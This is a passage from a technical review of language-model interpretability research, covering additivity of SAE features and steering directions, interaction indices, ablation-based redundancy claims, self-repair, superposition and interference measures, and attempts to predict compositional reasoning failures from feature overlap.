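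Ma and colleagues applied the measure to three models released between 2023 and 2025 (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B), using six tasks with 1,000 prompts each. The tasks were copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun, recalling a fact, completing a sentence with one of two names, and comparing numbers. The median first-order residual ranged from 0.015 for the two-names task in Mistral to 0.082 for pronouns in Llama, so on a typical prompt individual effects predicted more than 90 percent of the variance for every model and task.

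Adding terms for pairs of features improved the predicted ranking of new subsets in all 18 combinations of model and task, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the pairs with 120 randomly chosen three-feature terms gave worse predictions, so the improvement did not come only from having more terms to fit.

These results could mean only that the remaining layers are close to linear, which would give any set of directions a low residual. To check, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 SAE contributions with random mixtures that spanned the same space and had the same sum. The SAE features had a lower median residual than the random mixtures in all 18 comparisons. The gap was large for verb agreement in Mistral (0.022 against 0.120) and negligible for number comparison in the same model (0.065 against 0.066).

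The low residuals come from layers 21 to 24, late in each model. For number comparison in Llama, the residual was 0.32 at layer 8 and 0.06 at layer 21. Features have fewer layers left to interact in after layer 21, and random mixtures of features showed a similar decline with depth. But for copying in Llama, the residual rose from 0.20 at layer 8 to 0.26 at layer 27. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings, as one would expect of almost any smooth function. The features were the most active ones on each prompt, so the results may not hold for pairs of concepts that a researcher would choose to study.

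Steering was much less additive. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions. The residual was 0.64 with individual effects alone and 0.39 when pairs were added. Results varied by subject. Adding pairs cut the residual from 0.92 to 0.57 in chemistry but raised it from 0.77 to 0.93 in law. In law, the formula with pairs had therefore fitted patterns that didn't carry over to new combinations.

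Two features of the experiment may account for part of the difference. First, a direction added at layer 12 changes the activations that reach layer 30, where another direction may be added. Second, the score was the share of correct answers, which changes only when the model switches to a different option. Two directions that are each too weak to change an answer may change it together, and this counts as an interaction even if their effects on the model's internal scores for the options add up exactly.

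### Shapley values and interaction indices

The residual describes a set of features as a whole. To divide credit for the output among the features, researchers often use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for cooperative games. The method adds features one at a time in every possible order, and a feature's value is the average change in the output when it is added. For the output z₁ + z₂ + 2z₁z₂, the first feature added contributes 1 and the second contributes 3. Each feature's value is the average, 2, and the values sum to the full output of 4.

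Shapley values split an interaction among the features involved, so the output 2z₁ + 2z₂ gives the same two values even though it has no interaction. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, studied models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical costs from age and smoking. In 45 to 57 percent of feature pairs with nearly equal Shapley values, the two features played different roles. For example, one feature might have the same effect in any context while the other's effect depended on the rest of the input.

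A Shapley interaction index measures the interaction itself. The standard version for pairs averages the four-cell contrast over backgrounds (the sets of other features that are present), giving each background size equal weight. The average in Ma and colleagues' theorem for p = 1/2 instead gives each background equal weight, so medium-sized backgrounds get the most total weight because there are more of them. If the contrast changes with the background, the two averages can differ.

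Neither average shows how many features an interaction involves. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* scores each pair of features by comparing what a feature contributes when it is added before its partner with what it contributes when added after. Redundant features contribute mainly when added first, and synergistic features mainly when added second. When the output is the product of three features, each pair scores about −0.7 on a scale where −1 is perfect synergy, even though predicting the output takes all three.

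Exact Shapley values and indices require the output for every subset of features, which takes about a billion runs for 30 features. In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) measured interactions between words and parts of images. To reduce the number of runs, they kept only the features estimated to be most important by a score based on gradients and attention, then sampled backgrounds at random. This selection can miss two features that are perfect backups for each other, because changing either one alone doesn't change the output.

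All these measures also depend on a baseline, the value that stands in for a feature when researchers remove it. Zero is a natural choice for SAE features, which are usually inactive, but other methods use an average or a value from another input. Suppose the output is x₁ × x₂ and both features equal 3. If removal sets a feature to 0, the output is 9 with both features present and 0 in the other three cases, so the contrast is +9, which looks like synergy. If removal instead sets x₁ to 2 and x₂ to 5, the output is 9 with both present, 15 with only x₁ present, 6 with only x₂ present, and 10 with both removed. The contrast is then 9 − 15 − 6 + 10 = −2, so the same computation on the same input looks like redundancy.

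Like a negative four-cell contrast, a negative index doesn't establish redundancy, even with a fixed baseline. Oh gives an example in which each feature is on half the time and removing a feature means averaging over its two states. If the output is A OR B and both are on, either is enough by itself, and the index is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. If the output is A AND B, with A on and B off, A would matter if B were on, but the index is also 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25. In tests on models with known interactions, labels based only on a feature's own value and its interaction with its partner never distinguished the two situations. Oh's method, which also used what the remaining features did without the feature in question, identified each situation about three-quarters of the time.

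Kim and colleagues use a separate score for redundancy, which is high when the joint effect of two features is close to the larger of their separate effects. The score would also be high if one feature were useful and the other did nothing, because their joint effect would be that of the useful feature alone.

### How ablation reverses the pattern

So far, the separate effects have come from adding features to a background. Most interpretability studies instead start with everything present and remove features. Removing features reverses the inequality, as three simple rules with an output of 0 or 1 show.

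| Rule | Drop without A | Drop without B | Sum of separate drops | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (A OR B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are needed (A AND B) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A activates B, which produces the output | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If either of two features is enough to produce an output, removing one does nothing and removing both destroys the output, so the joint drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops. If both are needed, removing either one already destroys the output, so the joint drop is smaller than the sum. The result is the same when the features form a chain in which one activates the other. Under ablation, a joint drop larger than the sum therefore indicates redundancy, while a smaller one suggests that both features are needed or that they act one after the other.

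In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from a study of Geneformer, an 18-layer model trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells. Its SAE features correspond to biological processes such as cell division. Across 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathway, the median ratio of the joint effect of ablation to the sum of the separate effects was 0.74, and no pair had a ratio above 1. Kendiukhov then ablated eight sets of three features in 200 cells and measured the changes in features at layer 17. For sets from a single pathway, the average ratio was 0.59. Of 5,000 measured effects, 94 percent were smaller than the sum and 0.14 percent were larger. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy that increases as more features are removed, and as evidence that the model has no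 logic gates that need several features at once.

But an AND gate, where every feature in the set is needed, would also give ratios below 1, with 1/2 for two features and 1/3 for three. Two perfectly interchangeable features would have no separate effects and a large joint effect, a pattern the study almost never found. Ratios below 1 can be consistent with partial redundancy if other effects lower the ratio, but the ratios are not evidence of partial redundancy.

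A chain of features fits the experiment's design better. Each set contained one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11, usually from the same pathway. If the layer 0 feature helps activate the layer 5 feature, removing the first already removes part of the second's effect. Such chains exist in Geneformer. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) found that ablating a DNA-damage feature at layer 0 strongly reduced a feature at layer 5, and that ablating the layer 5 feature reduced a cell-division feature at layer 17. Ablating the layer 0 feature alone also affected the layer 17 feature, as expected in a chain.

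Features can also overlap in what they affect. If two features both feed an intermediate one, and ablating either switches it off, the sum of their separate effects counts that loss twice, though it happens only once when both are ablated. Effects may also saturate, because an SAE feature's activation can't fall below zero. Geneformer's SAEs allow only 32 active features at each position, so once ablating A has pushed a layer 17 feature out of those 32, its activation is zero and ablating B can't lower it further.

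The way the study measures effects could produce low ratios even if the effects were additive. It uses Cohen's d, the average change divided by a standard deviation. Based on the procedure in the paper on circuit tracing, this appears to be the standard deviation of the change across cells. Suppose that removing A lowers a feature by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that removing B does the same, independently of A. Each has a d of 1. If the changes add up, removing both lowers the feature by 2 on average, but the standard deviation also grows, to √2. The joint d is then 2/√2, or 1.41, and its ratio to the sum of the separate values is 0.71. For three features, the ratio is 0.58. These are close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59. If the changes rose and fell together across cells, the ratios would be even lower, at 0.50 and 0.33.

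The study also adds up absolute values of d. If removing A raises a feature and removing B lowers it by the same amount, the joint effect and the ratio are both zero, even though the effects are exactly additive. Opposite effects occur in practice, since about 20 percent of the effects in the circuit-tracing study were increases.

The raw, signed changes from each ablation would show whether the joint effects fall short of the sum. To test whether the features form a chain, Kendiukhov could measure whether the later features are still active after the first is removed, or repeat the experiment with features from the same layer. Without these checks, the ratio of 0.74 does not support redundancy or the absence of logic gates.

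### Self-repair

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example of self-repair. In self-repair, the rest of a network compensates when researchers ablate a component, so an important component can look unimportant.

Most of the early evidence for self-repair dates from 2022 to 2024. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) trace it to the study of GPT-2 small that discovered the backup heads. A later study of Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, found compensation between whole layers and named it the Hydra effect. Callum McDougall and colleagues identified a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict. Removing the source of a prediction therefore also removes its suppression. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found neurons that behave similarly. They attributed another part of self-repair to normalisation, a step that rescales activations,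 and concluded that the process was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

These findings mix two processes. A backup is inactive, or nearly so, until the main component fails, whereas a counterweight is already active and offsets part of the main component's effect. Suppose the main component adds 5 to the score of the right answer and a counterweight responds by subtracting 2, for a net effect of 3. Ablating the main component lowers the score by only 3, because the counterweight also stops subtracting 2. A researcher who expected a drop of 5 might conclude that the network had made up for 2 points of the loss, even though no new component became active.

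Ahmad and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by weakening a component gradually instead of deleting it. They studied how four models from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the margin between the two answers. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal value (a dose of +1) through a neutral midpoint (0) to their value for a matching statement with the opposite answer (−1). At each step, they measured how much other directions later in the model contributed to the right answer. A backup that switches on should contribute little until the main signal is weak enough, then rise. A counterweight's contribution should change steadily:

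contribution = own + γ × dose,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main neurons. A negative γ means that the direction works against the main signal, and a positive γ that it passes the signal on.

Of the 81 directions that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the response in the cases checked.

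This is good evidence that much of what looks like repair is opposition that was there before the ablation, but it doesn't show that all of it is. Ahmad and colleagues selected directions that promote or suppress words to do with truth, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. They tested only one task, which had a one-word answer, and a gentle curve would also look fairly straight between the doses they used. Three of the ten heads in GPT-2 small didn't follow the rule. In models with two main neurons, slightly weakening both changed the later directions by more than the sum of the separate changes. The researchers explain that when they weakened only one neuron, the other still carried part of the signal, which means the main neurons themselves were partly redundant.

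*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (November 2026) finds both suppression and a backup response in the same model. It removes ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more are removed, the heads that suppress copying weaken until almost no suppression is left, while the net contribution of the backup heads grows. The paper then compares removing the retrieval heads entirely with cutting only their direct connections to selected later heads. The backup heads contribute more after the full removal, but the cut leaves their contribution roughly unchanged or slightly lower, even though the copy-suppression heads do respond to it. The backup heads must therefore be responding to something other than the loss of direct input, such as changes that reach them through other components. A steady counterweight could still work indirectly in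 this way, so the result doesn't decide between the two explanations for these heads.

Researchers can also search for backups by ablating components together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ablates the main components first, then ranks each remaining component by how much the effect of ablating it has grown. For two components, this growth is the four-cell contrast with its sign reversed. In 11 of 12 held-out test cases, the growth matched the repair the study measured by intervening on the components. Adding the top-ranked components to a circuit worked better than adding random ones in all eight models tested besides GPT-2.

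However, an ablation effect that grows once the main component is removed doesn't by itself distinguish a backup from a counterweight. In the example above, removing the counterweight while the main component is in place raises the score by 2, so its ablation effect, measured as a drop in score, is −2. After the main component is gone, removing the counterweight changes nothing, so its effect is 0. The effect has grown by 2, just as a backup's might grow from 0 to 2, although the counterweight never helps to produce the right answer.

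## What is interference between concepts, and how is it measured?

Features interfere when their directions overlap in the layer that stores them. The interference appears whenever the next layer, or a researcher's probe, reads one feature from an activation that contains several. This differs from interaction, which can occur when later layers process features together.

### How overlap becomes cross-talk

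Suppose an activation is the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_nw_n, where each w is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and each f is the strength with which that feature is active. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the dot product of the activation with w_i, which gives

reading of i = f_i + the sum, over every other feature j, of cos(w_i, w_j) × f_j.

The first term is the value we want, and the rest is cross-talk. Each of the other active features adds its strength times the cosine between its direction and w_i. If "French" and "dog" have a cosine of 0.3, a French text (strength 1) about dogs (strength 2) gives a reading of 1.6 for French. An English text about dogs gives 0.6, although it contains no French. With a cosine of −0.3, the French text about dogs would give only 0.4. Cross-talk can therefore make an absent feature look present or hide one that is there.

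Networks can remove some of this cross-talk. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in a plane with directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5. When one feature is active with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. But when all three features are equally active, their contributions cancel and the activation is the same as for an input with none of them, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs.

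Superposition makes some overlap between features unavoidable, but each overlap can be small. With n features in m dimensions, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))) or more. This limit, the Welch bound, is only 0.022 for 65,000 features in 2,000 dimensions. An overlap of that size hardly matters between two features, but it becomes a problem when many active features each add a little interference.

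### The toy models of 2022

Much of the current thinking about interference goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which showed that small networks learn to store more features than they have dimensions. The paper used artificial inputs made of known features, each of which was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A network compressed the features into fewer dimensions, then rebuilt each one by taking a dot product, adding a constant (the bias) and applying a ReLU. Errors on some features counted more than errors on others.

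When the features were active on every input, the network stored only the most important ones. With five features and two dimensions, it gave the top two perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, meaning that each was active on fewer inputs, the network stored more of them by letting them share dimensions. The less important features began to share first, initially in pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in other arrangements. Sparse features are rarely active together, so cross-talk between them causes less error than leaving some of them out. Without the ReLU, the network stored only as many features as it had dimensions, however sparse they were. A negative bias also helped by pushing small positive cross-talk below zero, where the ReLU removes it, though the bias weakens the true signal too.

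Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. If all feature directions have length 1, a feature's share is 1 divided by (1 + the sum of its squared cosines with all other features). Each feature in an opposite pair has a share of 1/2, and each of three features spaced 120 degrees apart has a share of 2/3. The shares can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

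*Toy Models of Superposition* warns that it is very unclear which of its results carry over to real networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same toy model with all features equally important. In this setting, a network that stores more features than it has dimensions may still leave some out, depending on the data and the number of dimensions.

### How many features can a layer hold?

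The amount of cross-talk depends on how the small overlaps add up. In 2,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.022, positive or negative. Suppose 100 features are active at strength 1 and we read some other feature. If all 100 contributions have the same sign, the cross-talk is 2.2, over twice the size of a real signal. If the signs are mixed, the contributions mostly cancel, leaving about 0.22. Cross-talk therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features in the worst case, but typically only with its square root.

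*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) analyses the worst case, in which each of n features must be readable by a fixed dot product, to within a set error, whichever k features are active. The number of dimensions needed grows roughly as k² log n. Random directions achieve this, and no other arrangement can do much better. Because the number of dimensions grows only logarithmically with n, a layer can hold an enormous number of features as long as few are active at once. Adding a bias and an activation function to each dot product, as a neuron does, doesn't significantly raise that number.

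*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) analyses the typical case. For a given set of k active features and randomly chosen directions, the number of dimensions needed to make a reading error unlikely grows only as k log n. The table applies both papers' formulas to 65,000 features, with a largest allowed error of 0.5, no noise, and a failure probability of at most 1 percent.

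| Features active at once | Dimensions that suffice for every combination | Dimensions that suffice for a given combination |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21,400 | 1,310 |
| 20 | 85,700 | 2,620 |

Doubling the number of active features quadruples the number of dimensions required in the worst case and doubles it in the typical case. The figure of 85,700 dimensions exceeds the number of features, so a network could instead give each feature its own dimension. In Vompa's simulations, which used 64 to 512 dimensions and 40,000 trials per setting, an approximation based on the same reasoning closely predicted the failure rate when failures were rare.

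The worst-case analysis overstates interference in language models because it covers combinations of features that never occur in text. The typical-case analysis could understate it because it assumes that feature directions are random. If features that often occur together also overlap systematically, their contributions won't cancel.

A better decoder, which searches for the sparse set of features behind an activation, needs only about k log(n/k) dimensions to recover every combination. This is a classical result from compressed sensing. A single dot product can't do this search, but Vompa notes that language models could do something like it over several steps. They might then hold features that ordinary SAEs can't recover, because ordinary SAEs read each feature in one step.

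Computing with overlapping features is harder than storing them, because cross-talk in one layer feeds into the next. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes two earlier approaches. In one, a network m dimensions wide alternates computation with error correction and can simulate a sparse circuit about m^1.5 units wide. In the other, the network applies a threshold after every stage, and its capacity is close to m².

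### What cosines leave out

Most measures of interference use only the features' directions. The cosine measures how much two features overlap, and coherence is the largest absolute cosine between any two features in the set. If at most k features are active, each with a strength of at most 1, cross-talk can't exceed k times the coherence. For example, with ten active features and a coherence of 0.02, cross-talk is at most 0.2. The average squared cosine measures how crowded the whole set is.

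*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) measures crowding by estimating the effective number of features an SAE uses. This number is e^H, where H = −Σ p log p is the entropy and p is each feature's share of the total activation. Four features with equal shares count as four, but if one of them accounts for nearly all the activation, they count as little more than one. Dividing the effective number by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true value. It doesn't show which features interfere with each other, and more crowding doesn't always do more harm. Training image classifiers to resist adversarial attacks (small changes to an input that are designed to cause errors) sometimes raised the effective number of features while making the classifiers more robust.

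The cosine between the directions that store two features can be a misleading measure of interference, because a network may read a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it. Interference depends on the overlap between the direction used to read one feature and the direction that stores another. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". Suppose a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. Reading "cat" by taking the dot product with (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for "happy". Reading "happy" with (0, 1.25) gives 1 for "happy" and 0 for "cat". There is no cross-talk, even though the storage directions overlap heavily.

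Garg and colleagues prove that even features stored in nearly the same direction can be read accurately this way. But this requires vectors longer than 1, and a longer reading vector also amplifies noise. If all vectors have lengths close to 1, each feature's reading and storage directions must be nearly the same, and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

Cosines also give an overlap between two features that never occur together the same weight as an overlap between two that very often do.

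### Effective interference

In September 2026, Costa and Tolooshams proposed a measure that includes both overlap and use. The effective interference between two SAE features is

I = ρ × π × M,

where ρ is the cosine between their directions, π is the share of inputs on which both are active (not the number 3.14), and M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs.

| Pair | ρ | π | M | I |
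|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large overlap, almost never together | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 5 | 0.0003 |
| Nearly perpendicular, often together | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.01 |

The second pair's cosine is one-twelfth of the first's, but its effective interference is 33 times larger. The ranking reverses again on inputs where both features in a pair are active, where the first pair's interaction averages 0.6 × 5 = 3 and the second's only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. An average over all inputs can therefore hide a strong but rare interaction. Costa and Tolooshams separate the three factors for this reason, and all three are worth checking when studying unusual combinations of concepts.

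When two arrows are added, the squared length of the result is the sum of their squared lengths plus twice their dot product. A pair therefore adds 2I to the average squared length of the SAE's reconstruction, which Costa and Tolooshams call its energy. The interference is constructive if I is positive and destructive if I is negative.

They trained four kinds of SAE on activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small language model from 2023. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with a target of 40 active at a time. The simplest version used the same direction to read each feature and to rebuild the activation, with no bias and no adjustable scale. Cross-talk between active features then makes the reconstruction less accurate, so training should push apart the directions of features that are active together, but this pressure doesn't apply to features that are never active together. The results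 matched this prediction. During training, the squared cosines across the whole dictionary rose while effective interference fell from its peak, so tracking only the cosines would have given the wrong impression that interference was getting worse.

Costa and Tolooshams then gave the SAEs other ways to compensate for cross-talk. Suppose a feature should have a strength of 2 when active, but other features add 0.5 to its reading on average.

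- A bias of −0.5 corrects the average reading, though not the variation from one input to the next.
- A gain, which multiplies the reading by a constant, also corrects the average if it is set to 0.8, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.
- A separate reading direction can avoid the cross-talk, as in the example of "cat" and "happy".

The biases and gains the SAEs learned closely matched the values predicted from their average cross-talk. The match was closer for two of the four kinds of SAE than for the others.

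With any of these additions, features that were often active together could keep overlapping directions. The effect was largest with separate reading directions. Ignoring their signs, the constructive and destructive terms then added up to about 40 to 50 percent of the reconstruction's energy, with a net contribution of 15 to 25 percent. At the midpoints of these ranges, constructive interference made up about a third of the energy and destructive interference removed about an eighth. In the simplest version of the SAE, sizable positive and negative terms largely cancelled, so the net figure alone can hide a lot of interference.

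These numbers also depend on the SAE's settings. When Costa and Tolooshams allowed more features to be active at once, pairs of features were active together more often but with smaller strengths, and net interference showed no consistent trend. An SAE that splits one concept into two features would also produce different numbers from one that doesn't.

Costa and Tolooshams point out that effective interference describes how an SAE divides up activations, and that its sign does not indicate whether the interference is helpful or harmful. Constructive interference makes a reconstruction longer, which improves it only if it was too short. The effect of interference on a model's behaviour depends on what later layers do with the features, so researchers need separate tests to learn whether overlapping concepts cause errors.

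### Is overlap a cost or a useful structure?

Elhage and colleagues treat interference as a drawback of storing extra features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note, extends this view to the connections between features. If the features in two layers overlap, the weights between the layers also connect unrelated features. Olah and colleagues call these accidental connections "essentially noise", since the network gains nothing from them. When they trained the same toy network from two different random starting points, the useful connections matched across the two runs, but the accidental ones showed no relation. In a more realistic toy network, useful and accidental connections could be the same size, so researchers can't separate them just by discarding small weights. A better test is to remove each connection and check whether the network's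 errors increase, but a large model has far too many connections to test them all.

Prieto and colleagues argue that overlap can be useful when features are correlated. Their autoencoder for Wikipedia text placed "Christmas" near "December". Words about the Beatles were too rare to get nearly independent directions, and the autoencoder could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when given only that word. It did much better in real text, where overlap with the other words improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the held-out samples that contained "Beatles". When similar samples didn't contain the word, the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal from the same overlap.

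This kind of overlap was more common when the network had few dimensions. With 200 dimensions for 10,000 words, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights, because a network that relies on correlations can reconstruct its input with smaller weights. Developers usually train language models with such a penalty, which may help to explain why these models contain similar clusters.

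The benefit lasts only as long as the correlations hold. A network that partly infers "Christmas" from "December" should detect "Christmas" less reliably in an unusual context, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July". Such combinations are a good test of whether a model can use two concepts independently.

Correlations also affect whether the same overlaps appear every time a network is trained. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten small classifiers in each of several settings and compared the cosines between classes across networks. With uncorrelated inputs, the cosines in different networks had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.18, so most of the arrangement was accidental. When correlations linked all the classes, the figure rose to between 0.80 and 0.92. Overlap that recurs across networks probably reflects the data, although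 it may still cause errors.

A network can arrange concepts meaningfully for reasons other than a lack of room. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one US city to another, such as north-west from Denver to Seattle. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no cities were correlated in the data. The network's representations of the cities still formed a map, because it had learned their coordinates. Keeping only the part of the representations that encoded the coordinates reduced accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing that part reduced it to 22 percent. Nearby cities have similar representations because they have similar coordinates, and pushing them apart would destroy information the network uses.

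Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Costa and Tolooshams mention this as an example of overlap that may reflect a meaningful relationship. The circle could arise because neighbouring days occur together more often in text, or because the model stores each day's position in the week to calculate with it. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features are active together. If the two don't match, the model has probably learned a value such as a position or an angle.

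Much of the disagreement disappears once the kind of data is specified. The main experiments in *Toy Models of Superposition* used independent features, so a network could learn nothing about one feature from the others, and overlap could only do harm. Prieto and colleagues used correlated words. Olah and colleagues probably wouldn't count the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" as noise either, since removing it would make the reconstruction worse. Nobody has measured how much of the overlap in a large language model is accidental and how much is useful, and we can't find out from an autoencoder trained on lists of words.

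### Making features nearly perpendicular

Even useful overlap is a problem for a researcher who wants to change one concept and leave the rest alone. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference*, try to prevent this by making features nearly perpendicular. They compare the output after an ideal intervention, which affects only the chosen feature, with the output after a real one. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove an upper limit on the average squared difference between the two outputs. This limit is proportional to the average squared cosine between features and also grows with the number of active features and the size of the intervention.

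The proof that small overlaps keep side effects small assumes that the model reads each feature along the direction that stores it. A model that reads features along different directions from those that store them can remove much of the cross-talk, so even heavily overlapping features need not cause large side effects.

Miller and colleagues took a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 65,536 features and trained it further on mathematics problems, with a penalty on the squared cosines between feature directions. They inserted the SAE halfway through Gemma 2 2B, so that all information had to pass through its features, and then fine-tuned the model around it while keeping the feature directions fixed. Stronger penalties reduced the overlap between features, and the model's accuracy on a standard test of school mathematics did not differ significantly from that of a version trained without the penalty.

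In one demonstration, Miller and colleagues replaced the feature for "Mike" with a feature for words that begin with "aqua" in a problem about how many pages Mike writes in a year. The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still got the right answer, 624. They tested similar swaps with 12 features for first names on 3,960 problems and concluded that the penalty made interventions more isolated without harming the model's reasoning.

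First names are an easy case because they don't affect the arithmetic in a word problem. A harder test would be to change one of two concepts that often occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas". Separating their directions could make it easier to change one without affecting the other, but it could also remove overlap that the model relies on. The experiment applied its penalty to randomly chosen features, whether or not they were ever active together. The results of Costa and Tolooshams suggest a more selective penalty, aimed at features that are often active at the same time. The experiment also changed the model to make its features easier to separate. It therefore shows that researchers can build a model with more isolated features, but not that they can intervene as cleanly on the original one.

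## Does interference predict which combinations a model gets wrong?

A model can answer each part of a question correctly and still fail when it has to combine them. For example, it may name John Boyne as the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and give Boyne's birth year as 1971, yet answer incorrectly when asked what year the book's author was born. If overlapping directions cause such errors, the amount of overlap might predict which combinations will fail.

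### Knowing the parts and failing on the whole

Ofir Press and colleagues described this compositionality gap in GPT-3 models in 2022. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured it in later models as the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong although it gets each step right separately. On four tasks, the gap was 72 percent in the smallest version of Llama 3 and 39 percent in the largest. It was 49 percent in GPT-4o but 18 percent in o4-mini, which can write out intermediate steps before it answers.

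Newer models do better even when they have to answer without writing out their reasoning first. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, from January 2026, Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7 percent of the two-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 46 percent, and 60 percent when Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler. The filler contains no information about the answer, so the gain probably comes from the extra computation it allows.

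Interference is only one possible reason for the gap. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models trained on invented facts recalled each fact perfectly but combined two of them no better than chance unless they wrote out their reasoning. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to answer questions with two, three or four steps. As the number of steps increased, the models needed exponentially more training data and linearly more layers. A model may therefore fail because it has seen too few combinations or has too few layers, even if its concepts don't overlap.

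The model may also not combine the parts at all. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for intermediate answers in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 using the logit lens, which reads the activations at each layer as if they were the model's final output. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus", the lens typically showed the English word "authentic" before "auténtico". When the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, the lens didn't show the director's name at all, even when the year was right. The model seems to work out some answers in steps and get others directly.

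Direct answers were more common on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's representation gives roughly the answer's representation. Across tasks, the fit of such a vector explained 65 percent of the variation in how visible the intermediate answers were, but only 10 percent of the variation in accuracy.

### How Adversarial Concept Search works

In June 2026, Jennifer Meng Lu, Ruochen Zhang and colleagues proposed *Adversarial Concept Search*, a four-step method for predicting failures from the overlap between the parts of a question.

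1. Collect activations for each part separately. For the birth year of the author of *1984*, these are the activations at the end of "author of 1984" and at the end of "birth year of George Orwell".
2. Subtract cluster means. Activations form clusters according to the type of task, the format of the prompt and other background properties. Subtracting the average activation of its cluster from each one leaves more of what is specific to the concept.
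3. Compute the compositional interference (CI) of each combination.
4. Rank the combinations from the highest CI to the lowest, without running them. The model should fail most often on those at the top.

For a combination with n directions a₁ to a_n,

CI = the largest value, over all i, of (1/n) × Σ |cos(a_i, a_j)|,

where the sum runs over every j other than i. In words, the method adds up each direction's overlaps with the others, takes the largest total and divides it by n. Two features with a cosine of 0.6 score 0.6/2 = 0.3. Suppose we add a third feature, with cosines of 0.1 and 0.2 to the other two. The totals are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3, so the score is 0.8/3, or 0.267.

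The score fell even though the third feature only added overlap. Lu and colleagues divide by n so that combinations don't look difficult just because they have more parts. But the theory behind the measure concerns the undivided total, which rose from 0.6 to 0.8. Dividing by n doesn't affect the ranking of two-step questions, which always have two directions, but it can change how combinations of different sizes rank.

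The score also leaves out the sign of each cosine. Unlike Costa and Tolooshams's effective interference, it doesn't account for how often the features are active together either. The method depends partly on test results, because Lu and colleagues choose the layer that works best on 10 percent of the combined examples.

### Results in three settings

Lu and colleagues tested each ranking by running the combined inputs and measuring the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is roughly the share of failures among the top-ranked examples, averaged over many cut-off points. The baseline is the overall failure rate, which is about what a random ranking scores. The table gives examples from each setting.

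| Setting | Model | CI ranking | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 12 dimensions, 4% of commands | 0.459 | 0.297 |
| Two-step questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Two-step questions | OLMo-7B | 0.836 | 0.786 |
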